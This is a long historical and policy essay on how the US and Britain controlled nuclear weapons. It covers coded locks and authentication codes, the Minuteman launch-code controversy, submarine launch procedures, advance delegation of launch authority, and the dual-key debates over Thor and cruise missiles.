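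Bellovin points out that the pattern of pulses is unclassified. Publishing it does not make a lightning strike more likely to reproduce it, whereas publishing a lock's code would defeat the lock. Multiplying probabilities does not work for security either, because an intruder chooses what to attack, and what he learns from defeating one barrier may help him with the next.

A system with several human checks can fail even without an intruder. In 2007 the US Air Force unknowingly flew six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed the warheads were missing for 36 hours. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes five checks that should have caught the error. Each failed, partly because people relied on one another and had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist. If five people each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a mistake,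 all five should miss it only once in 100,000 times, but only if they check independently.

Many weapons will not arm until sensors detect the motions of a real flight, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. This protects against accidents on the ground and means that a thief would need the missile as well as the warhead. Such sensors would not have worked for atomic demolition munitions, which soldiers would have carried to a target and set off with a timer. These munitions were also too small and simple for designers to bury a lock out of reach, so the army kept them in special containers that detected tampering.

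### Codes that unlock and codes that prove an order

An enabling code unlocks a device, while an authorization code proves that an order is genuine, which is why War on the Rocks calls it an authentication code. The card that an American president carries holds authorization codes. They identify the president to the officers who would carry out an order, but they would not unlock a bomb. The Department of Defense uses the term more loosely and also applies "authorization code" to a code that bomber crews need for a pre-arming circuit, although that code functions as an enabling code.

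*Nuclear Command and Control* gives a toy example of how a code can prove that an order is genuine. A commander can order an attack on country A or country B by sending a number from 0 to 999. Under the secret key, even numbers mean A, odd numbers mean B, and a genuine message leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. So 12 is a valid order to attack A, and 349 is a valid order to attack B. An enemy who knows the scheme but not the key has a 1-in-337 chance of forging an order. But if he intercepts the message 12, he can add 337 and redirect the attack with certainty, so a practical scheme has to make altering an order as hard as forging one.

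A forged order might fool an honest crew, but it would not open a locked weapon unless the forger also had the enabling code. A thief with a stolen enabling code could open the lock without any order, although an honest crew would not act on the code alone. NATO's procedure in 1996 included further checks on the order. Allied commanders sent instructions to the unit that would deliver the weapon, while American commanders separately told the American custodians to hand it over. The custodians had to receive a valid order through both channels before releasing the weapon.

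If one headquarters holds all the enabling codes, the loss of a command post or radio link that General Lemnitzer feared could disable the whole stockpile. But Elliott writes that the codes are more likely to leak the further down the chain of command they go. Bellovin reports that the United States keeps encrypted lock codes at air bases, where nobody can read them until they receive the key in a message. He suggests that the president's order could carry that key, but this is only a plausible guess.

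The equipment that stores the codes also needs protection. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes tests of a control device for airborne command posts, which was built to destroy itself if an enemy was about to capture it. Fragments of its memory chip survived, so engineers rewrote the software to split each key between two separate places on the chip. The codes must also be protected during maintenance. A central system needs to derive each weapon's code from a master code, but a technician who learns one weapon's code must not be able to work out the master code from it. This requires a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to perform but impractical to reverse.

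This problem may connect the locks to the history of public-key cryptography, in which each user has a pair of keys and can publish one of them. At a retirement colloquium for the Sandia cryptographer Gus Simmons, Jim Frazer, a former chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency, said that Kennedy's 1962 order had led the agency to invent the method in the 1960s. Simmons agreed. Bellovin found the British claim to the invention better documented, and the parts of Kennedy's order and its supporting memorandum that he could read don't mention public-key cryptography. Codes of 6 or 12 digits are also far too short to serve as public keys, and a public-key lock from the late 1980s never got beyond a prototype. Bellovin guesses that the need to prove who had sent an arming code may have led the agency to digital signatures instead. *Nuclear Command and Control* says that American systems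 now use public-key cryptography to protect the master code, but it cites no source. Bellovin and the book could both be right if the method is used in the equipment that manages the codes and not in the locks.

### How slowly the better locks spread

Better designs took decades to replace the old ones. In 1974 some American nuclear weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no coded lock, and it took about two more years to fit locks to the remaining battlefield weapons. In 1981, nearly twenty years after Kennedy's order, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks. Accounts vary a little. Bellovin applies this figure to all the locks, and *Nuclear Command and Control* describes the old devices as four-digit code locks, which could include categories A and B. By any of these accounts, many weapons still had locks that a patient thief could have opened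 in hours or days. The last mechanical locks went out of use around 1987.

Part of the reason was resistance from the armed forces. Bellovin writes that officers resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted, and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. They accepted the locks when they saw that locked weapons could go closer to the front, because Soviet troops who captured them could not use them. Elliott finds it ironic that a device meant to restrain the use of nuclear weapons made it easier to spread them around.

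### Use control in current weapons

The official term for all these measures is use control. Its aims are to ensure that a weapon works promptly when the proper authority orders its use and to prevent or delay its use otherwise. The Department of Defense shares the work with the Department of Energy, which designs and builds the weapons, and with the National Security Agency.

According to *Nuclear Surety*, most modern American locks include a switch that accepts multiple codes. Some weapons also have a command disablement system, which lets a person disable the warhead without an explosion. Others have an active protection system, which detects attempts to reach critical components and automatically destroys those components. The handbook says neither system is on every weapon but does not say which weapons lack them.

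In Elliott's table of the arsenal around 2005, bombs for fighter aircraft, the kind the United States keeps in Europe, had category F locks, while bombs and cruise missiles for the large bombers had category D. The weapons most likely to be stored on an ally's soil therefore had the longest codes. Elliott could not establish what kind of lock, if any, the ballistic missile warheads had. The European stock is now far smaller than when the locks were new. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, put it at about 100 bombs.

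Personnel now use computers to manage the codes. In 1995 American engineers began to develop a code management system that lets personnel recode and lock weapons more quickly, and it became fully operational in November 2001. This equipment has had ordinary software problems, such as a possible Year 2000 fault in a cryptographic processor that technicians had fitted to weapons in 1997.

Officials' newest concern is that someone might corrupt a lock before it reaches the weapon. The Department of Energy's 2024 order requires protection against components with malicious content that could override or weaken use control. It also calls for locks and similar features to work from as early as possible in assembly until as late as possible in dismantlement. In its *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), the department requests money to prevent and detect such subversion in the weapons and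 in the facilities that design, build and test them.

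## Minuteman missiles and submarines: the always-never dilemma

In 1962 General Lemnitzer feared that a lock could leave American units unable to fire their weapons, while Representative Holifield feared rebellious colonels in an ally's army. The political scientist Peter Feaver later named the conflict between these fears the always-never dilemma. A nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use, and never work otherwise. The forces that the United States operated alone show how it weighed these two demands when it had no allied crews to worry about.

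### Feaver's terms

In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, a statement to a Senate committee, Feaver (2017) explained both demands. If an enemy thinks a clever first strike would leave the American arsenal unusable, it has a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis. But even one unauthorized explosion could escalate to general nuclear war. A good system should therefore fail safe, meaning a fault does not set off a weapon, without failing "impotent", meaning nobody can fire.

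Measures that keep weapons usable on command provide positive control, and measures that prevent any other use provide negative control. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, Narang (2019) explains how scholars classify states by how they balance the two. Assertive command favors negative control, and coded locks are one of its tools. Under this system, forces that lose contact with their leaders cannot fire. Under delegative command, the people who hold the weapons can still use them if the leaders are dead or communications are cut.

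A single device can seldom improve both kinds of control. A lock adds a condition for firing, which makes both authorized and unauthorized use less likely, while a backup adds another way to fire, which makes both more likely. For example, two officers might each have, independently of each other, a 1 percent chance of turning rogue and a 1 percent chance of being dead when a genuine order arrives. If firing takes both of them, the chance of a rogue launch is 1 in 10,000, but a genuine order fails about 2 percent of the time. If either can fire alone, the chance of a rogue launch is about 2 percent, and a genuine order fails 1 time in 10,000. A code does better than a second officer only because it can accompany a genuine order and be absent from a false one, and this advantage depends on the code arriving.

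Feaver also warned of a "paradox of control". The more tightly senior commanders restrict the units below them, the more reason those units have to find workarounds that the commanders may not know about.

### The Minuteman code

The Minuteman is a long-range missile that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos in the United States. The first missiles went on duty in 1962, and the force grew to 1,000 within a few years. They belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which also ran the long-range bombers. Two-officer crews controlled the missiles from buried launch centers.

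Bruce Blair was one of those officers in the early 1970s and later researched nuclear command. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described asking Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, about the locks on the missiles. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation and considered them essential. When Blair told him that SAC had set the locks to all zeros and that every crew knew it, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged". According to Blair, the launch checklist told crews to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialed in a digit other than zero. He wrote that SAC worried less about an unauthorized launch than about the locks interfering with a wartime order, and that it did not activate them until 1977.

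The Air Force denied this, stating in a document prepared for Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) answered with technical manuals and SAC's declassified history. The manual in force in June 1973 shows a panel with eight numbered switches, which crews normally kept at zero. To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned another switch 45 degrees, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. The March 1978 manual added that step. According to SAC's history for 1977, SAC removed the "launch enable code" from the launch centers and installed panels that needed a code sent with the launch order.

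These documents establish the main part of Blair's charge, that before 1977 a crew had everything it needed to unlock its missiles. The lock therefore offered no protection against the crew. It is less clear whether the zeros were the code. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch released a "secure code" to another panel, so the zeros may have been only a switch setting. The Air Force's denial would then be literally true, but the lock still would not have stopped the crew. The documents also don't show SAC's motive. Blair's claim that SAC meant to get around McNamara's safeguard is plausible and would fit Feaver's paradox well, but it rests on his own account.

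Blair gave different impressions of why SAC changed the system. In 2004 he mentioned the change right after describing his own campaign, which included a 1977 article about terrorists seizing nuclear weapons. In 2015 he gave a more mundane explanation, which SAC's history supports. SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Each crew would then be on duty more often, so SAC decided to let one officer sleep during the shift. This relaxed the two-man rule, which required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near nuclear weapons or their controls. The new code made up for the lost supervision. Blair added that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years.

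Until then, the main safeguard had been that a launch required several people. Both officers had to turn their keys, and so did a crew at another launch center. But Blair told Burr that two crew members could have composed a valid launch order and that it could have gone out to the entire strategic missile force. He thought that command of the most destructive American weapons had for decades leaned "much more strongly toward always".

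### Submarines

American missile submarines went without coded locks even longer. An enemy could hardly capture one intact, and no allied troops were aboard, so the dangers that had justified the locks in Europe barely applied. Submarines were also harder to communicate with than silos. A submarine on patrol survives by staying hidden, so it listens but does not transmit. If an order arrived without the code, asking for it would risk revealing the submarine's position.

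The Navy divided the work of firing among the crew instead of relying on a lock. John Weinstein, then a Navy official, described the rules in a late-1980s article for the Naval Submarine League. Only a two-man team could get the keys to the fire control system, only the captain had the keys to the missile launchers, and only the weapons officer controlled the firing key. The captain, the executive officer and a two-man team all checked that the order was genuine. The captain and executive officer then each had to authorize the launch, and the captain could stop it at any time.

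Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, point out that such rules divide the ability to act among several people, making it more likely that weapons are used only on a proper order. They also cite reports that American captains are expected to make contact if a launch order seems out of place. One captain said that in peacetime he would insist on confirmation and a justification. A code cannot provide this safeguard, because a president who had lost his mind could still send a valid one.

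The weakness of the Navy's system was that everyone who had to agree to a launch was on the same submarine. According to a 1986 memorandum cited by Weinstein, the rules would stop a group as well as an individual from launching without authorization. But Narang counts the Cold War submarines among the forces whose crews could have fired even after losing contact with national leadership. The rules made a conspiracy difficult, but a large enough group could have launched without anything from shore.

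Weinstein's praise for the Navy's communications also undermines the case against a code. He wrote that aircraft, ships and land stations would all transmit a launch order, and that contact with submarines on alert had been virtually unbroken for two decades. If so, a code in the same message would have arrived just as reliably, as Wiesner had argued about the weapons in Europe. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article (1988), however, accurate Soviet weapons could destroy some of the communications facilities on which the submarines depended. But Navy policy already forbade a captain to fire without an order from the president or a successor, even if communications failed.

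In 1992 a federal commission on nuclear safeguards recommended a device that would make a submarine launch depend on a message from outside. The Navy had it fully in place by October 1997, 35 years after Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. To launch, the crew now needs a key from a safe that nobody aboard can open until the combination arrives with the launch order.

### Britain's unlocked weapons

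Britain did not put coded locks on its own bombs. The WE.177, its main air-dropped nuclear weapon from the late 1960s until 1998, used a cylindrical key like a vending machine's, with a different pattern for each live bomb. A commander could not send such a key by radio, so someone near the weapon had to have it.

Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, had wanted stronger safeguards. He told Denis Healey, defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, that the government would need to be certain of "ironclad" control over any weapons it deployed. The World Socialist Web Site (2007), citing archive papers shown on the BBC program *Newsnight*, quoted the Royal Navy's reply that it was "invidious to suggest" that its officers might defy clear orders in difficult circumstances. American officers had resented the locks for the same reason, but in Britain the objection prevailed and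 the plan went no further. The argument is poor because a lock also protects against thieves and impostors, not just disloyal officers.

Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, gives a much better reason for leaving British submarines without locks: the policy of "last resort". Gower, a retired rear admiral, had been the Ministry of Defence's senior official for nuclear command policy. Britain keeps one missile submarine on patrol at all times. Each new prime minister writes every submarine captain a letter with instructions in case an attack destroys both the government and its means of sending orders. The captain may open the letter only after a long series of checks. Until then, only the prime minister knows what it says, so an enemy cannot assume that destroying London would prevent retaliation.

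A code held in London would defeat this policy, because nobody would be left to send it. The government could put the code in the safe with the letter, but then the crew would again have everything needed to fire. Gower infers that each submarine already sails with all the information it needs to launch.

Far fewer people have the authority to fire nuclear weapons than have the ability. After Britain and France issued a joint nuclear statement in July 2025, defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that only the prime minister could authorize firing British nuclear weapons, according to UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*. Without a lock, this rule depends on submarine crews obeying it.

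### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 5,000 nuclear weapons. Each has a 1 in 5 million chance per year of unauthorized use without a lock, and a 1 in 50 million chance with one. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a war in which the president orders the weapons' use, and that in 5 percent of such wars the order arrives but the code does not. For simplicity, assume that a missing code keeps the whole force from firing, and that an unlocked force always fires when ordered.

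Over 10,000 years, the unlocked force would have an average of ten unauthorized uses. The locked force would average one, but would also fail to fire in an average of five of its 100 wars. Because the lock prevents nine unauthorized uses and causes five failures, it is worthwhile only if a failure to fire is less than 1.8 times as bad as an unauthorized use. If better communications reduce the chance of a missing code to 0.5 percent, the lock causes an average of only 0.5 failures, and the limit rises to 18.

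| Cost of a failure to fire, if one unauthorized use costs 1 | Harm without a lock | Harm with a lock, code missing in 5% of wars | Harm with a lock, code missing in 0.5% of wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 26 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 251 | 26 |

Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about the lock. A general who thinks that a force that fails to fire means national defeat will choose a row near the bottom. Someone who thinks that, once deterrence has failed, firing back would only kill more people may choose the top row, where the lock is always worthwhile. The probabilities are uncertain too. No unauthorized nuclear explosion has ever occurred, so the historical record is of little help in estimating how often to expect one.

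The example also treats the chance of war as fixed, which contradicts Feaver's argument about first strikes. If an enemy learned that the code might not arrive, and the yearly chance of war therefore rose from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, there would be ten more wars in 10,000 years. Those wars alone would outweigh the nine unauthorized uses that the lock prevented. The British letters are an extreme case because a prime minister writes them for a situation in which a code from London would almost certainly not arrive.

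### What made locks acceptable to commanders

A lock can improve positive control indirectly, by letting commanders handle their weapons differently. Officers in Europe had dropped their resistance to locks once they saw that locked weapons could go closer to the front. Because headquarters could hold back the codes until someone ordered the weapons' use, commanders could also move them out of their few guarded storage sites early in a crisis, before an enemy could destroy many at once.

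Suppose that, in the invented example, early dispersal saved the force in ten of the 100 wars in which it would otherwise have been destroyed on the ground. The lock would then prevent more failures than it caused, so even a general who cared only about being able to fire would want it.

Minuteman missiles and submarines had little to gain from this, because a Minuteman stayed in its silo during a crisis and a submarine on patrol was already dispersed. SAC accepted a working code because it saved on crews.

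### Delegating the decision in advance

A government can also keep its weapons usable after an attack on its leadership by authorizing officers in advance to use them under stated conditions. According to Blair (2014), declassified studies concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders.

In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers trace the American practice to an authorization that President Eisenhower gave in May 1957. It allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances when there was no time for the president or a successor to decide. Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself. Between his presidency and Gerald Ford's in the 1970s, up to seven senior commanders had this kind of authority. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962,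 NATO's supreme commander had prior permission to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

Some of the instructions were alarmingly broad. Under one plan, if the president was dead or missing, certain attacks would trigger a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders respond against only one of the two countries and keeping the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear.

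Feaver and Geers see advantages in delegation. It costs almost nothing, while a communications network that could survive every possible attack would be unaffordable. It also keeps legal authority with the president, who can set narrow conditions and take back control once communications are restored. The alternative, passing the presidency down the line of succession, might be too slow, and few of the successors would be ready to manage a nuclear war.

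But delegation conflicts with coded locks. An officer with permission to fire cannot use it without the code, so he must have the code too. He must also be able to issue an order that his subordinates will accept as genuine, whether or not the president's conditions have been met. The lock would then no longer restrain him, though it would still restrain a crew or a thief. Feaver and Geers therefore add civilian control as a third demand, which can conflict with the other two. Their example of the risk is General Curtis LeMay, who had led SAC for years. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

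The case for delegation was arguably strongest for air-defense missiles, which had to be fired within minutes to be useful. They would explode mostly over the United States and Canada, so an unauthorized shot would be less likely to start a wider war than one that landed on enemy territory. Even so, Eisenhower worried about giving officers advance permission to use weapons that could endanger allies.

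Narang argues that every nuclear state eventually gives its forces the ability to fire, and that the important difference is when. He believes China waits as long as possible, perhaps until after suffering a nuclear attack, while other states may hand over that ability early in a crisis. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, considers early delegation especially dangerous because it makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side has crossed the other's red lines.

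In 1976 the United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of its advance permissions. The following year SAC took the enabling codes out of the Minuteman launch centers, which centralized the ability to fire, just as the planned revocation would have centralized the authority. American planners were still considering delegation in the 1980s as a way to deal with an attack on the leadership, and whether any such permission exists today is secret.

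## Britain: two keys for Thor missiles, a promise for cruise missiles

Britain hosted American-built nuclear missiles twice during the Cold War, and its government had a different kind of veto each time. From 1959 to 1963, the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated Thor ballistic missiles that needed both a British and an American key. From 1983, American crews operated cruise missiles that had no British key. Britain relied on a promise, known as joint decision, that the two governments would agree before anyone fired the missiles, but no device enforced it.

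### Who owned Thor

Thor had a range of some 1,500 miles and could carry a 1.44-megaton warhead, about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. President Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, agreed in principle to base the missiles in Britain in March 1957, while they were repairing relations after the Suez crisis, and a formal agreement followed in February 1958. Sixty missiles stood in groups of three at sites in eastern England and the Midlands. They came under joint British and American control, whereas the similar Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey came under NATO's supreme commander. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) reconstructs the British arrangement from government archives and the recollections of RAF officers.

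Britain owned the Thor missiles and RAF crews manned them, but the United States owned the warheads. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an American detachment kept custody of the warheads, received American orders to release them, ran its own communications and trained the British.

The key had a political purpose from the start. The Labour opposition was attacking the government for having so little control over American nuclear operations in Britain. In December 1957 an American diplomat reported that the British wanted a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over any missiles later placed at American bases. The word "appear" suggests that the British cared about public opinion as well as control over launches. But the draft technical agreement of January 1958 set out a procedure with two real keys.

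### How a launch would have run

Orders to fire would have reached each squadron through two separate channels. The American order would have gone from Strategic Air Command through its 7th Air Division, and the British one from the Air Ministry through RAF Bomber Command. One launch control officer described the 15-minute countdown to Twigge and Scott in five phases:

1. The crew checked the equipment and targeting data and began the countdown.
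2. The shelter rolled back, and the crew raised the missile and entered the targeting data.
3. They loaded the fuel and rechecked the data and the valves.
4. They switched the missile to internal power and topped up its liquid oxygen if necessary.
5. They received authenticated launch codes, the British and American officers turned their keys, and the engine started.

The crew could pause with the missile upright but unfuelled, eight minutes from launch, or fuelled, two minutes from launch. The liquid oxygen froze some components after about two hours, so no more than 15 of the 60 missiles could wait fuelled at once.

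The RAF officer's key launched the missile, and the American officer's key armed the warhead. With only one key turned, the missile could have been launched without a nuclear explosion, or the warhead armed without leaving its launcher. The launch codes served to confirm that the order was genuine but did not unlock the weapon, because the United States never fitted permissive action links to Thor.

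### How far each key was an obstacle

Twigge and Scott judge that the British veto was much firmer than the American one. Only one American took part in a launch, and he could hardly have raised, fuelled and fired a missile while an RAF crew tried to stop him. The British veto therefore depended as much on the crew as on the key.

The American veto depended on one officer, a key he normally kept in a safe, and the wiring behind the keyhole. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force quickly corrected the fault in all the missiles. Another RAF officer recalled that finding ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to expose weaknesses. Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed its missiles in a crisis, though they found no sign that any crew considered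 it.

The faults caused embarrassment again two decades later. In February 1983 David Owen, a former foreign secretary, wrote to Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, about a reported incident with Thor's controls. Thatcher (1983) replied that the sources immediately available did not confirm it, and she ordered an investigation. By the end of March, she had accepted that there were "some mechanical faults" but maintained that firing had always required two people. This did not fully settle the matter, because two RAF officers could satisfy a two-man rule, whereas a dual-key arrangement needs a person from each government.

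The Americans had also given up a stronger safeguard than the key, which was storing the warheads separately from the missiles. Under that original plan, preparing the missiles would have taken 57 hours if the warheads were at Lakenheath, an American air base, or 24 hours if they were at the main Thor bases. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 the two governments decided to keep the warheads on the missiles, which cut the time to 15 minutes. A letter to the American secretary of state that month pointed out a legal difficulty, which was that if the only real American control was one of two firing keys, the British could cite their own key to claim exclusive custody too.

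The keys were nevertheless useful for publicity. Time described newspaper photographs of an American major with a set of keys around his neck, and of the switch they fitted, which was marked "War" and "Peace". The pictures were meant to reassure readers but alarmed some of them.

### The Murphy-Dean understanding

The promise of joint decision was older than Thor. Clement Attlee and President Truman had agreed on it in 1951, and Winston Churchill and Truman published a version in a communiqué in January 1952. Under that version, the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision "in the light of the circumstances at the time". The communiqué contained no procedure for reaching that decision.

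In a secret agreement of 7 June 1958, the American diplomat Robert Murphy and his British counterpart, Sir Patrick Dean, set out how their leaders would decide on an attack. *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (Murphy and Dean, 1958) states that the two leaders "would speak personally with each other". If they agreed to attack, each would then send orders through his own military. The procedure covered Strategic Air Command's units in Britain, RAF bombers carrying nuclear weapons and the Thors.

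The procedure had important limits. If radar or other means showed that an attack was under way, Strategic Air Command could send its alert bombers toward their targets before the leaders had spoken, although the aircraft could not pass a set line without further orders. The United States could also move its units out of Britain, and the procedure did not apply to American forces elsewhere. Britain had therefore gained a say only over American nuclear attacks launched from its territory.

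The same promise covered the Thor missiles and the American bombers, but only Thor had a British key. If Macmillan had refused to attack, his own crews could have kept the Thors on the ground, but he would have had to trust Eisenhower to hold back the bombers.

### Why a second key would cost £1 billion

In December 1979 NATO decided to base 464 American cruise missiles in Europe, partly in response to new Soviet missiles. A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft with a warhead. Britain agreed to take 160 of the missiles on 40 mobile launchers, at Greenham Common and later Molesworth. The United States would own and operate them.

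Britain could have had a dual key if it had bought the missiles and launchers and provided the crews, while the Americans kept only the warheads. In January 1983 Thatcher (1983) told Owen that this would have given Britain "physical control", but that the government had decided against it in 1979. Peter Blaker, the armed forces minister, had told Parliament fourteen months earlier that the government made this choice to save money (Hansard, 1981).

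In February 1983, according to Hansard, Blaker estimated that 160 missiles would cost about £1 billion over ten years. This included launchers, spares, and support and training equipment, but not pay for the crews, who would have numbered well over 1,000. Hansard also records that a government spokesman in the House of Lords gave a similar figure and added running costs of tens of millions of pounds a year. Almost all of this money would have paid for a missile force rather than a second lock. Spread over ten years, £1 billion was about 0.6 percent of the annual defence budget.

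Blaker used the price of the whole force because of precedent. In every earlier dual-key system, he said, the host country had owned and operated the missile, aircraft or gun, and the other country had owned the warhead. Britain's Lance missiles in Germany worked this way. He said people called such an arrangement a dual key even if it had no physical lock.

The precedent of tying a veto to ownership made some practical sense, as Thor had shown. A lone British officer with a key in an American launch crew would have been in the same weak position as the American officer at a Thor site. But a coded lock could have required a number from London as well as one from Washington, and American officials had discussed such a lock for Europe in 1961, so ownership was customary but not technically necessary for a veto. When William Rodgers, a former defence minister, asked Blaker whether Washington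 still insisted on ownership, Blaker said the government had not raised the question because it was satisfied with the existing arrangements.

### The case for a physical "No"

Owen and Rodgers had left Labour to help found the Social Democratic Party. Owen's file on the subject in the University of Liverpool's archives runs from November 1982 to November 1983. In February 1983 he asked Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, whether RAF personnel with the missiles would have their own chain of command and whether crews would follow Thor's launch procedures. According to Hansard, Heseltine replied that Britain had owned Thor, but the United States would own the cruise missiles. He said a jointly manned force under British and American commanders would accompany them.

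Rodgers set out the case in a Commons debate on 7 February, recorded in Hansard. He had supported NATO's 1979 decision and still did. He wanted the president and the prime minister each to make an explicit decision, send it separately, and have their own personnel carry it out in the firing system. He suggested joint crews and a British communications channel, neither of which would require Britain to buy the missiles. He wrongly thought that Thor's keys had been permissive action links, but his argument did not depend on this.

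He also found a gap in the wording of the promise. The Thor agreement had required a joint decision to "launch" the missiles, while the 1952 communiqué mentioned only the "use of these bases". In a crisis, the mobile cruise missiles would leave their bases before firing. Rodgers asked repeatedly whether the promise covered launching and arming them. Blaker insisted that the promise required a joint decision, not just consultation, but refused to give details.

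David Penhaligon, a Liberal MP, would accept the missiles in some circumstances, but only with dual control. He worried about a "maverick President" who might fire them whatever the British government did, and he wanted the prime minister to have "a physical 'No'". He did not believe cost was the real obstacle, since the government was ready to spend £10 billion on Trident, its new submarine missile system. Later that year, according to Hansard, the Labour MP Bryan Gould asked what Britain had to lose by demanding a key, even if the Americans were completely trustworthy.

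The dual key was popular. About 35 Conservative MPs signed a motion for one before its sponsor agreed to withdraw it. According to Hansard, Lord Jenkins of Putney cited a poll in November in which 94 percent of the public wanted a dual key. He favoured one himself and did not say how the pollsters had worded the question, so the exact figure may be unreliable.

The government replied that the arrangement for joint decision was binding and had worked for thirty years. New prime ministers and presidents had reviewed and reaffirmed it, including the Labour prime ministers under whom Owen and Rodgers had served. In her letter of 31 March, Thatcher added that the Soviet Union had to see the allies stand by decisions they had made together.

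### What ministers said in private

Thatcher discussed the key with a small group of ministers on 8 March 1983. Minutes of the meeting, published as the UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), show that they worried mostly about the alliance. The missiles were supposed to convince the Soviet Union that an attack on Europe would bring an American nuclear response. A second key would add a way for that response to fail, so ministers thought it would weaken deterrence. They also feared that asking for one would suggest that Britain wanted to "restrain the United States". If the Americans concluded that Britain had lost confidence in them, they might become less cooperative over Trident.

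Ministers also thought a British key might jeopardize the whole 1979 decision because of its effect on other allies. Italy was already pressing for some form of dual control. West Germany had accepted missiles only if at least one other European country took them on similar terms, and its domestic politics ruled out even an indirect share in control of a weapon that could reach Soviet territory.

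The £1 billion does not appear in the minutes of 8 March. Cost may well have decided the matter in 1979, but by 1983 the government was justifying the choice to the public on financial grounds while its leaders discussed it in private as a diplomatic matter.

According to the UK Cabinet minutes, ministers meeting on 28 March doubted that anything short of a dual key would fully calm the public, and called Thor an "unhelpful precedent". Thatcher told her negotiators to leave open the possibility that domestic pressure would force Britain to ask for a key. This gave Washington a reason to help her find stronger public language.

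### Strengthening the promise

British officials had meanwhile begun to rewrite the Murphy-Dean agreement. They wanted it to require a joint decision before the missiles left their bases, as well as before anyone fired them. The Americans objected that moving weapons to safety was a matter for military commanders. Ministers settled on a compromise in which Britain would normally have to approve dispersal, but NATO's supreme commander would have standing authority to order it in an emergency. Thatcher would formally use her right of decision to give him that authority in advance.

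As a practical safeguard, Heseltine also planned to add about 200 RAF troops to the 220 he had already promised, so that Britain would supply up to two-thirds of the guard force. Ministers believed the missiles could not leave their bases without active British cooperation. The guards would have been in much the same position as the American sentry beside an allied bomber in 1960, though in far greater numbers. They could have obstructed a launcher or shot at it, but the weapon would have worked without them.

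Ministers also considered an arrangement closer to a key. The prime minister's consent would have gone to the base through a separate British channel, and an order to fire would not have been valid until that consent arrived. This would have depended on American crews obeying the rule, because nothing in the weapon would have enforced it. The minutes record no decision to adopt the arrangement.

On 28 March Heseltine suggested ordering RAF officers and Ministry of Defence police to report any dispersal of the missiles immediately, so that the government could try to have it reversed if ministers had not approved it. He did not want the Americans to know about these orders. He made the suggestion even though ministers publicly called the arrangements fully effective.

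Burr (2021), in *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles*, identifies the revised text as the Wright-Eagleburger Agreement, after the diplomats who negotiated it. On 12 May, according to Hansard, Thatcher told Parliament that the arrangements applied to cruise missiles "whether on or off bases". This closed the gap Rodgers had found. She also said that nobody would fire a nuclear weapon from British territory without the prime minister's agreement. Ministers had hoped that President Reagan would make the same commitment publicly. Two weeks later he said in an interview that neither country would act independently, and called this "a sort of veto power". In November, as the missiles were about to become operational, Thatcher called joint decision "tantamount to a British veto", The Guardian (1983) reported.

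### Would a key have mattered in a crisis?

| | Thor | Cruise missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the missile | Britain | United States |
| Owner of the warhead | United States | United States |
| Launch crew | RAF, with one American officer | American |
| British action needed to fire | Turning a key | None in the firing system |
| If the prime minister refuses | The RAF crew does not turn its key | The president has promised not to fire |
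| If nobody can reach the prime minister | The missile stays on its launcher | The outcome depends on American orders |

A host government with a key can block a launch without trusting its partner, whereas a promise protects it only if the partner keeps it, perhaps while under attack and with minutes to decide. The last row of the table may matter more than deliberate betrayal, because a broken telephone link was at least as likely in a nuclear war.

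The dual-key system came closest to a test in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. The dual key did not prevent this because it controlled only the launch. Nobody ordered an attack, so the crisis did not test the keys.

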